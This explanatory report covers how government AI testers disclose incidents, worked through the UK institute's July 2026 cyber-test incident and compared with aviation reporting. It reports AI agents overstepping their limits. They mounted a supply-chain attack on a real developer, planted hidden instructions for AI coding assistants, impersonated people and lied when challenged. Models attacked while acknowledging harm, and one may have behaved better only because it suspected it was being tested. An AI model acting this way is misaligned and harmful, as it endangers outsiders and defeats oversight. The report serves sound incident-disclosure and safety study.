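# Public disclosure of incidents found when governments test AI models

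## What government testers do and what counts as an incident

Government bodies in several countries test artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before the developer releases them, to learn what the models could do if misused or left to act alone. These bodies include the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Tests normally produce scores and observations, but occasionally an AI agent (a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps) attacks a third party's software, a filter against misuse fails, or a model shows an unexpected ability. The tester then has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. It usually also needs the goodwill of the company whose product is involved in order to run the next test.

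### Who runs the tests, and with what access

AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, a report on a July 2026 incident, describes the institute's role as evaluating what the most capable models can do and exposing risks before they reach the public. To measure hacking skill, AISI staff put an agent into a cyber range, which is a simulated network, and give it a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent works alone inside a virtual machine that separates it from the institute's other systems, and staff can later read a transcript of what it did.

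The models in these tests are often less restrained than the ones customers use. Developers usually ship their strongest models with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous behaviour. AISI can switch these off, because a test in which a filter stops the model shows that the filter works, but little about what the model could do for somebody who got round it. AISI's cyber tests also gave agents open internet access as standard practice, since a capable attacker would have it too. The tester therefore handles a configuration more dangerous than anything on sale, and readers of the eventual report can easily miss that its findings do not apply directly to the public product.

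CAISI has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). President Donald Trump later ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), so "SI" in recent American documents means the same as "AI" did before. The center is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to the web page of that name from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although the page still lists an assessment under "CAISI".

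That page lists the centre's tasks, which include unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government. How independently it acts is uncertain. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials answered informally to a White House office, in a story that ran as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

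To test an unreleased model, or a released one without its filters, a tester depends on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and could refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and related research. Testers do not need permission to evaluate open-weight models, because the developers publish the model files for anyone to download. CAISI evaluated one of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST's news listing.

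### What counts as an incident

A testing incident is an event or finding during a test that caused harm, could have caused it, or shows a risk outside the test. The nearest official definition is narrower. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. The definition applies whether or not the incident affects anyone outside. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes misbehavior caused by instructions an attacker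 hid in an agent's input.

Much of what a government tester looks for also falls outside the American definition, because the tester directed or asked for the result. This is true when a tester tricks a model past its safeguards, and when a model scores high on a hacking test. Either finding may matter a good deal to the public, but a tester that relied only on the American definition to decide when to disclose would have no procedure for them.

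In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Its examples were agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data to unauthorised systems, or exploit vulnerabilities to break in. Under the guidance itself, misbehaviour that stays wholly inside a test can count as an incident, though someone who read only the press release might conclude that it does not.

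The term "near miss" also needs care because it has two meanings. In ordinary safety usage, it is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. The three agencies use it for an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent sends malicious code to a stranger, who refuses it, the agencies would class this as a control incident because the agent has already broken its limits. In the ordinary sense it would be a near miss, because nobody was harmed. A tester that publishes a count of near misses has to make clear which definition it is using.

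The guidance covers government testers because the agencies address it to organisations "training or evaluating" highly capable agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which fairly describes what AISI and CAISI receive. But duties have not been fully assigned. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 people, who took a wider view of incidents that included attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction. Clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users is among the tasks left for later, and that list does not include government testers.

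### Four kinds of incident

**The test affects outsiders.** In AISI's incident of July 2026, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Developers' own tests have also affected outsiders. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged over the summer that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. An affected third party, meaning a person or organisation outside the test who was affected by the incident, may have code to remove or an account to secure without knowing it. The tester must warn them without waiting to understand why the agent acted as it did, and repairing the model will not clean up their machines.

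**The model behaves unexpectedly, but nobody outside the test is affected.** Suppose an agent in a closed cyber range finds a file containing the answer and copies it instead of breaking into the simulated network. Cheating on agent evaluations is common enough that CAISI has written about it on its research blog. Nobody needs to be warned, but testers still have to work out what the episode means and who could learn from it. The developer will want the transcript, and other testers may have the same flaw in their ranges. Odd behaviour can also come from a badly built test. AISI found that faulty task prompts had contributed to the behaviour it saw in July, although some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. A tester who publishes before checking for such faults may present its own mistake as a property of the model. But if the tester never publishes, others will have to find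 the flaw themselves.

**The tester finds a safeguard weakness**, a way to make a model's protections against misuse fail. The familiar example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer questions it should refuse. The developer may be able to fix the weakness by retraining the model or strengthening the filter, and if the tester publishes the prompt before then, anyone can use it. Other companies may also need to know about the weakness, because their engineers may be able to use the information to improve their own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has run a scheme since 2025 under which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share such flaws with one another. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the scheme with concrete safety improvements across its member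 firms.

**The tester measures a dangerous capability.** Suppose beginners can plan a hazardous laboratory procedure with a model's help but not without it. Evaluators call this difference uplift, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is CAISI's draft guidance on measuring it, released for comment. There may be no victim and no flaw to repair, since the knowledge that makes the model dangerous may also make it useful to honest biologists. The developer can restrict access to the model or add filters, but it cannot recall weights that are already public. An embargo that lasts until a patch is ready may therefore never end. The decision about when to publish then depends on who will read the report, since early publication helps people who prepare defences, but malicious users can also learn from it which model to try.

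A high score is an incident when it reveals a risk that people outside the test face without knowing it. If the developer and the tester both expected the score, and the safeguards already account for it, it is an ordinary result.

One event can belong to several of these kinds. The agent in AISI's July incident reached outsiders and also tried to use social engineering on real people, which the institute had never observed before. The people it approached needed to be warned immediately, but an account of the new ability could wait for further analysis.

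### Three interests to weigh

Developers control voluntary access to their models, so government testers have an interest in keeping it. The public shares that interest indirectly, because a tester whom developers shut out finds nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for its member companies, argues that the value of information sharing erodes quickly once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Its brief, which is about sharing in general, is good evidence of what developers worry about, but much weaker evidence that any of them would turn a government tester away over an honest report.

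Developers, testers and the people an attacker might target all have reason to keep a working jailbreak or attack script out of circulation. Testers also have reason to keep their test questions private, because a test loses its value if developers can train models on them. These are reasons to withhold methods and questions, but they seldom justify hiding the fact that an incident took place.

The public's right to know belongs to affected third parties, to anyone who uses or is exposed to the models, and to the legislators who oversee the testers. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups told the White House that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards and workings of its framework for early access to models. They accepted that confidentiality or national security might justify withholding some portions. Protect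 Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) makes a related case, under the US Freedom of Information Act, for disclosing the criteria agencies use to decide which companies can release their products. Both documents concern the review process rather than its findings. An incident may involve harm to particular people, which strengthens the case for disclosing findings, but a finding may also contain a method that ought to stay private, which weakens it.

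Security and the public's right to know conflict mainly over detail, so a tester can compromise by announcing that a safeguard failed without publishing the prompt that defeated it. Keeping access to a developer's models is harder to reconcile with the right to know, because the developer may object to the public learning of the failure at all. Security and access are usually both reasons to tell the developer first and the public later. They conflict when the developer wants silence about a weakness that other companies also need to fix. A tester may then find it convenient to describe a concession to the developer as a security measure.

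Embarrassment to the tester can also influence the decision, though it shouldn't. AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour it reported in July. The institutions also differ in how much their stated roles involve informing the public. AISI says its purpose is to identify problems, understand them and share what it learns. NIST's list of tasks for CAISI does not include telling the public about its test results.

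### Disclosure, notification and routine publication

Public disclosure makes information available to anyone, while private notification goes to a particular party with a reason to act, such as the developer, an affected third party or another agency. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish the two in their guidance, with separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. AISI, for instance, notified GitHub, where its agent had been active, before publishing anything.

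Private notification can protect the people a tester identifies, but not those the tester misses, and it gives outsiders no way to check the tester's account. A company that notifies the government submits to some outside scrutiny, but when a government tester notifies another public body, the whole matter may stay inside the same administration.

The Frontier Model Forum instead distinguishes ongoing information sharing, formal incident reports to an authority, and the work of containing an incident. None of these is public disclosure. The Forum also prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and other less severe events, so a tester who followed only this scheme could handle every near miss properly without telling the public about any of them.

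Routine publication of evaluation results also differs from incident disclosure. The tester plans it in advance, and it covers whatever the test set out to measure. CAISI's published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, are examples. Publishing them put no voluntary access at risk, so they are a poor guide to how the centre would treat an incident involving an American developer's unreleased model. Routine results also cannot replace incident disclosure. AISI found agents acting outside the test's scope in 10 of its 122 July runs, which a table of how often each model solved the challenge would not have shown.

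## A worked case: the UK institute's report of August 2026

AISI published an account of its July incident seven days after discovering it. In that time, the institute had to decide whom to warn, whether to name two companies whose cooperation it needs, how much of the agents' conduct to describe, and how candidly to discuss its own part in the incident.

### The test and what the agents did

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new, harder one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI (2026) explained in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of data, the "flag". The prompt listed the networks they could attack and ruled several systems out of bounds, but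 it did not specify what they could do on the internet.

In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 "unsanctioned" actions, meaning actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That effort began when the agent found a domain name in its sandbox's records and then found a real software developer whose email address used the same domain, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent wrongly concluded that the developer's projects offered a way into the simulated target. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it. It proposed a code change containing hidden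 malware to one project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. In another project, it planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. It also emailed two developers under invented names.

A stranger then warned on the project's page that the change was malicious. The agent denied this, edited the code, and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. The project's maintainer rejected the change. AISI's diagram of the episode, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, covers 34.5 hours.

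The other actions were less serious. A Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other company's agent had left in public view.

### Whom AISI told, and when

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI also suspended access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Anthropic models across the institute. It briefed the authorities the same day, including Britain's National Cyber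 Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

AISI next contacted the developers and the affected third parties, but the public record of these contacts is incomplete. OpenAI gave the date it heard from AISI. AISI did not date its notice to GitHub, but said the two had worked together to remove what the agents left behind and to notify the users the agents had approached. SC Media listed Anthropic, the maintainer and the student who gave the warning among those AISI contacted.

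| Who | When AISI told them |
|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre | 28 July, the day of discovery |
| OpenAI | 3 August |
| GitHub | Before publication; AISI's post has no date |
| The maintainer and the student | AISI's post has no date |
| Anthropic | AISI's post has no date |
| The public | 4 August |

The missing dates matter most for the maintainer and the student, who needed a warning most urgently. They had been dealing with malicious code and with people who did not exist, and they may have spent from a few hours to several days believing that a human criminal was responsible. Readers can tell from AISI's post that it warned them, but not how quickly.

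OpenAI heard six days after the discovery and one day before the public. AISI may have needed the time to find out that OpenAI's model was involved, since its staff spent "hours and days" going through the full set of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's part was small. But AISI had thought it prudent to suspend that model on the first day. OpenAI did not publicly complain about the notice it received. It thanked AISI for its partnership and said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration.

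### What AISI published and what it left out

The institute published a post for general readers and a 35-page technical report, numbered INC-2026-07-28-01. The post described the design of the test, the counts, the four most significant behaviours, the likely causes and the planned changes. The technical report summarised every case and included extracts from the agents' reasoning. In one extract, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent considered whether its surroundings were real.

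AISI named both developers, both models and GitHub. It de-identified the software project, the maintainers and the student by removing their names and identifying details, and used placeholders such as "PERSON_C" in the technical report.

The student remained anonymous for sixteen days, until Reuters (2026) identified him on 20 August as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old at the University of Texas at Dallas. The project was a network scanning program called myNetwork. Reuters confirmed his story through archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with to improve his portfolio. The fake accounts' replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, but he stood by his accusation after checking the code with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

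Demir chose to talk to Reuters, but the project's creator, whom Reuters could not reach, probably had no say in the coverage. SC Media later printed the creator's username. Because the agents had acted on a public website, others could find the names even though AISI left them out of its report. Withholding them was still worthwhile because it let Demir decide whether to come forward, and nobody needed his name to understand the finding.

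Reuters' account also shows that AISI's summary was slightly oversimplified. Near the top of its post, AISI wrote that a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve" the malicious code. In fact, Demir, who had no role in the project, raised the alarm, and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. Much further down, AISI mentioned a member of the public who had opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. But anyone who read only the summary would think that the project's ordinary review had worked, when the outcome had depended on someone outside the project.

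AISI's account of harm has a similar gap. It said that its investigation had found no resulting real-world harm, and that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A more specific diagram in the technical report shows that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox in which the outsider tested the code. "No harm" is a fair description, since people build such sandboxes to run dangerous code safely. But a general reader would probably have wanted to know that an AISI test agent gained access, however brief and confined, to a computer belonging to someone outside the test.

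AISI acknowledged that it had seen only a small number of events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. It also did not yet know when, or whether, the agent had understood that its targets were real people. It chose to publish without waiting for the answers because it considered the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

### The faults AISI admitted

The technical report listed five possible contributing factors, most of which were AISI's own choices or errors. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It conceded that it had judged the risk of doing so acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not instructed the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. Nobody was monitoring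 the runs with tools built to detect agents going beyond their task.

In a number of runs, AISI had mistakenly given agents on the harder range the prompt written for the easier one. This led the agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI also reported misbehaviour by agents that had the correct prompt, so outsiders could judge how much of the misbehaviour came from the model.

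AISI was more generous to itself about detection. It described itself as a capable organisation that had "identified this behaviour through our own procedures". That is accurate, but the procedure was general network monitoring, which picked up the traffic only because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Demir posted his warning while the agent was still running and able to argue with him, so he apparently recognised the attack before AISI did.

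The institute promised to require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and to add monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It also said it would check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### OpenAI's post and the incident at Irregular

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, with more detail about GPT-5.6 Sol than AISI's post for general readers had given. Besides using the abandoned token, the model had registered accounts with outside internet services and tried to work around account restrictions. It had also made a server inside the test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code intended for the simulated network, but the setup did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any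 real system had contacted the server. OpenAI called Anthropic only "another lab", but its post linked to AISI's, which identified the company.

The same post disclosed a second incident, at Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had set its agents a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name invented for the fictional target matched a real web address by chance, and the model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. It then found login credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI said the affected third parties had been told.

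In this case the developer, OpenAI, made the announcement, six days after hearing from the tester, Irregular. AISI was about as fast, taking seven days from discovery to publication. But OpenAI did not say which of its models had attacked the website, when this happened, or how many runs Irregular had checked, all of which AISI reported for its own incident. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement in which Irregular presented the discoveries as further proof of the need for rigorous testing and promised a white paper. The public therefore had a summary of Irregular's investigation from OpenAI, its customer, but no report from Irregular to compare it with.

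Anthropic had made a similar announcement on 30 July about three incidents in a misconfigured environment run by an outside evaluator. In one of them, too, a fictional target shared its name with a real website. OpenAI said Irregular had told it of related incidents involving other labs in the same environment, so both companies may well have been describing that environment.

Anthropic first counted three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts so that it could find incidents quickly. The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched some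 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The correction shows that when disclosure is fast, the first figures may need correcting, but this is a weak reason to wait. Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing the first three for outside review. The people affected in January had already gone about seven months without a warning, and a slower announcement would not have helped them.

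### How people received the disclosures

Willison recommended the technical report as a "fun paper", but he was surprised that AISI had run the agents with no network sandboxing. He thought it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets without sandboxing and with the classifiers switched off. He took both facts from AISI's own report. By disclosing them, the institute gave its critics their strongest evidence, although the critics would presumably have been harsher if Reuters had revealed the same facts two weeks later.

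Much of the coverage used the word "rogue". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) said the models "went rogue", and SC Media used the word in its headline. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) used it too, though Schneier, a security writer, prefers the term "genie behavior" for such episodes. To prevent one misunderstanding, AISI had stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, but the word "rogue" obscures this. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face earlier in the summer had exploited flaws to get out of their test environment, while AISI's agents used a connection that the institute had deliberately given them. Stronger containment would address the OpenAI case, but AISI's incident calls for a different decision about access.

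Out-Law reported that commentators had wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* compared Anthropic and OpenAI to duelling banjos, each answering the other's disclosure with one of its own. Both remarks were aimed at the companies. The suspicion fits AISI less well, because a public institute has no model to sell and would hardly have drawn attention to a faulty prompt if it wanted to advertise its competence. But AISI does have an interest in seeming necessary, and its post presented the incident as exactly the kind of thing it exists to uncover.

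Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the attack had "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, also told Reuters that human hackers had tried to trick a maintainer this way at least once before, and that autonomous agents could do it on a far larger scale.

AISI referred Reuters to its report and declined to comment further, and Anthropic did not respond. A tester can reasonably rely on a written report, because everyone gets the same facts and nobody improvises. But relying on the report left Demir to tell the human side of the story, and did not answer when AISI had warned him.

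### Access and investigation after the disclosure

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents. By the end of August it had resumed them under new conditions, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to use sealed sandboxes by default, confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable, state the limits of the exercise as instructions, and monitor runs as they happen. OpenAI said it would review its own approach to outside testing, including how testers notify it of incidents.

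This case provides some evidence on whether a tester loses access for reporting honestly. A developer did interrupt testing, but it was reacting to containment failures, several of which it had announced itself, and none of its new conditions restricts what a tester may publish. Both companies reacted politely, so this one case cannot show how a developer would respond to a report it wanted to suppress.

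AISI kept working with Anthropic on the question it had left open in August. Under agreed terms, a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses. AISI's was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

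The AISI researchers recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, the software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited this summary to add facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

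After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When the model claimed that the maintainer was simulated, its evidence was often weak. For example, it took a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

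Järviniemi and colleagues see this as support for the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own assessment as one of severe overreach and dishonesty.

The October results also changed the impression given by the August figures, in which one model took 17 of the 19 actions and the incident looked like a problem with that model alone. In the recreated scene, six of the seven models tested, including two of OpenAI's, frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, and the researchers suspect that it may have behaved better partly because it realised that someone might be testing its alignment. By publishing its first report before it understood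 the cause, AISI told the public of the attack eleven weeks sooner, but during those weeks the other models looked better than they should have.

AISI said in August that it intended METR to conduct an outside review of the incident and that the two were working out the scope. By the autumn it was sharing the transcripts with METR, but no METR review appears to have been published by early December 2026. Anthropic has separately analysed its model's behaviour, but the main independent evidence so far about AISI's own conduct is what Reuters pieced together from Demir's emails and the GitHub archive.

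## Choosing between confidential reporting and public investigation: aviation's two systems

After its July incident, AISI had to find out what its staff had done wrong and also tell the public about an attack on outsiders. People admit mistakes more readily in private, but the public has little reason to trust an account of an attack that nobody else can check. In American aviation, separate agencies do these two jobs. Pilots and others report errors confidentially to NASA, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

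The confidential system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

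The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules of flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA to collect the reports because, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it recognised that people would hesitate to confide in the agency that could punish them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

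### How NASA handles a confidential report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers file most of the reports, though anyone may file one. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and eventually returns it as a receipt, so the reporter can prove that they filed. NASA keeps no copy, so after returning the strip it no longer has a name to disclose.

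Two analysts read each report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can deal with it. NASA cannot order a correction, but the alerts often lead to one. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for an active part of the airfield.

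The analysts then choose which reports to study further, and may call the reporter with questions before returning the strip. They remove the names of the reporter and everyone else the report mentions, classify the event, and enter the report in a database anyone can search. Finally, NASA destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

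Editors use some judgement in deciding how much identifying detail to remove from a report. In NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the reporting system's newsletter, they replaced the airport names in one report with "ZZZ". They kept the name of Teterboro, in New Jersey, in another report because the controller who wrote it was pleading for a review of a particular approach there, and nobody could have acted on the report without knowing the airport.

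### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA makes reporters two promises. It will not ask NASA for a report or use one to punish anybody, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. And if it learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence so long as they reported the event to NASA and meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
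- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the competence to do the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it.

The FAA can still record the violation, and it waives the penalty only if the mistake was honest and the person reported it within ten days. Because of this deadline, NASA usually hears of an event while people remember it clearly.

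NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names attached in both cases. The NASA paper *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that voluntary systems usually have to exclude criminal and intentionally unsafe acts from their protection. Otherwise, someone who had deliberately endangered passengers could gain immunity by reporting it.

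### What the reports can and cannot show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 35 alerts. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. Only a fraction reach the public database in full, because analysts select the reports that merit closer study. An older InvestigateWest article put the share at 20 per cent and quoted the system's director as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997.

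NASA does not verify the reports. In its guide to the database, the FAA warns that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show. Some people play down their own part in what they report, and many who see a problem never report it. The FAA therefore advises against using the data to measure trends, but considers them very effective for spotting hazards.

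The number of reports can change for reasons other than safety. It fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A count of voluntary AI reports would have the same weakness. A developer that reported twice as many near misses as another might have worse models or more honest staff.

### Public investigation of accidents

An event leaves the confidential system once it becomes an accident, meaning that someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine regulators as well as airlines, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*. The board determines the probable cause and recommends improvements,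 but it does not assign blame and cannot force anyone to follow its advice.

The NTSB has about 400 employees, so it needs help from the companies involved in an accident. It names them as "parties" to the investigation, and their engineers work under its direction. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains how the board limits their influence. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in analysing the facts or writing the final report. They may propose their own findings, which the board places in the public docket, a file of the evidence that anyone can read. Readers can then compare a company's proposed findings with the board's conclusions.

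The NTSB publishes information about an accident in stages, which its *Media Resources* explains for journalists. A preliminary report appears after about a month and contains only facts. When investigators have finished gathering evidence, the board makes the docket public, including interview transcripts and laboratory reports. The final report, which gives the probable cause, takes one to two years. The board can issue urgent safety recommendations at any point, so a warning about a dangerous part doesn't have to wait for the final report. It publishes the aircraft's registration number but never the names of the people in the accident.

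Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB may disclose a company's confidential commercial information when necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of cause. The company must get at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment, but it cannot veto publication by calling something a trade secret. This is a useful precedent for pre-publication review because the company can point out errors and real secrets, while the investigator decides what to publish.

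To keep the board's conclusions out of court, Congress has also barred the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court struck out a report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The facts can still be used. Under the NTSB form that parties to an investigation sign, what they learn may eventually be used in litigation, but they must certify that they are not taking part to prepare for it. An injured passenger can still sue but has to prove the cause independently of the report.

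### Who may speak during an investigation

Parties to an NTSB investigation may not release information from it before the board does, unless the board approves. Boeing broke this rule in 2024, while the board was investigating why a panel called a door plug had blown out of a 737 Max 9 over Portland, Oregon, that January. At a briefing for journalists on 25 June, a Boeing executive disclosed unpublished information and speculated about the cause.

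The NTSB announced its response two days later in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to investigative information. The board said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing, where the company, unlike the other parties, could not ask questions. The board also reported the matter to the Justice Department.

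The NTSB (2024) explained its reasons in a letter to Boeing's chief executive. Some of what the executive had said was either inaccurate or new to the investigators. Boeing had also portrayed the inquiry as a search for the individual responsible, when the board was looking for the probable cause. The board argued that public statements about the investigation must be made "with one voice" to keep misleading information from the public and lawmakers. The letter was the board's second warning to Boeing that year.

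ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* noted that the NTSB could not fine Boeing and might have kept the company as a party to the investigation because it needed Boeing employees' expertise. Government testers similarly depend on AI developers. The NTSB still rebuked Boeing publicly and by name, but it had subpoena power to fall back on, which a tester with only voluntary access lacks.

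Other countries follow the same broad approach under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. *Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that states should publish a final report within twelve months where practicable, and otherwise issue recurring interim statements on progress and any safety issues found. These are binding standards, but some governments have failed to meet them. ICAO decided to update the annex after investigations had ended early or been handed over entirely to other organisations, so that final reports appeared late or not at all.

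### Protecting information that companies volunteer

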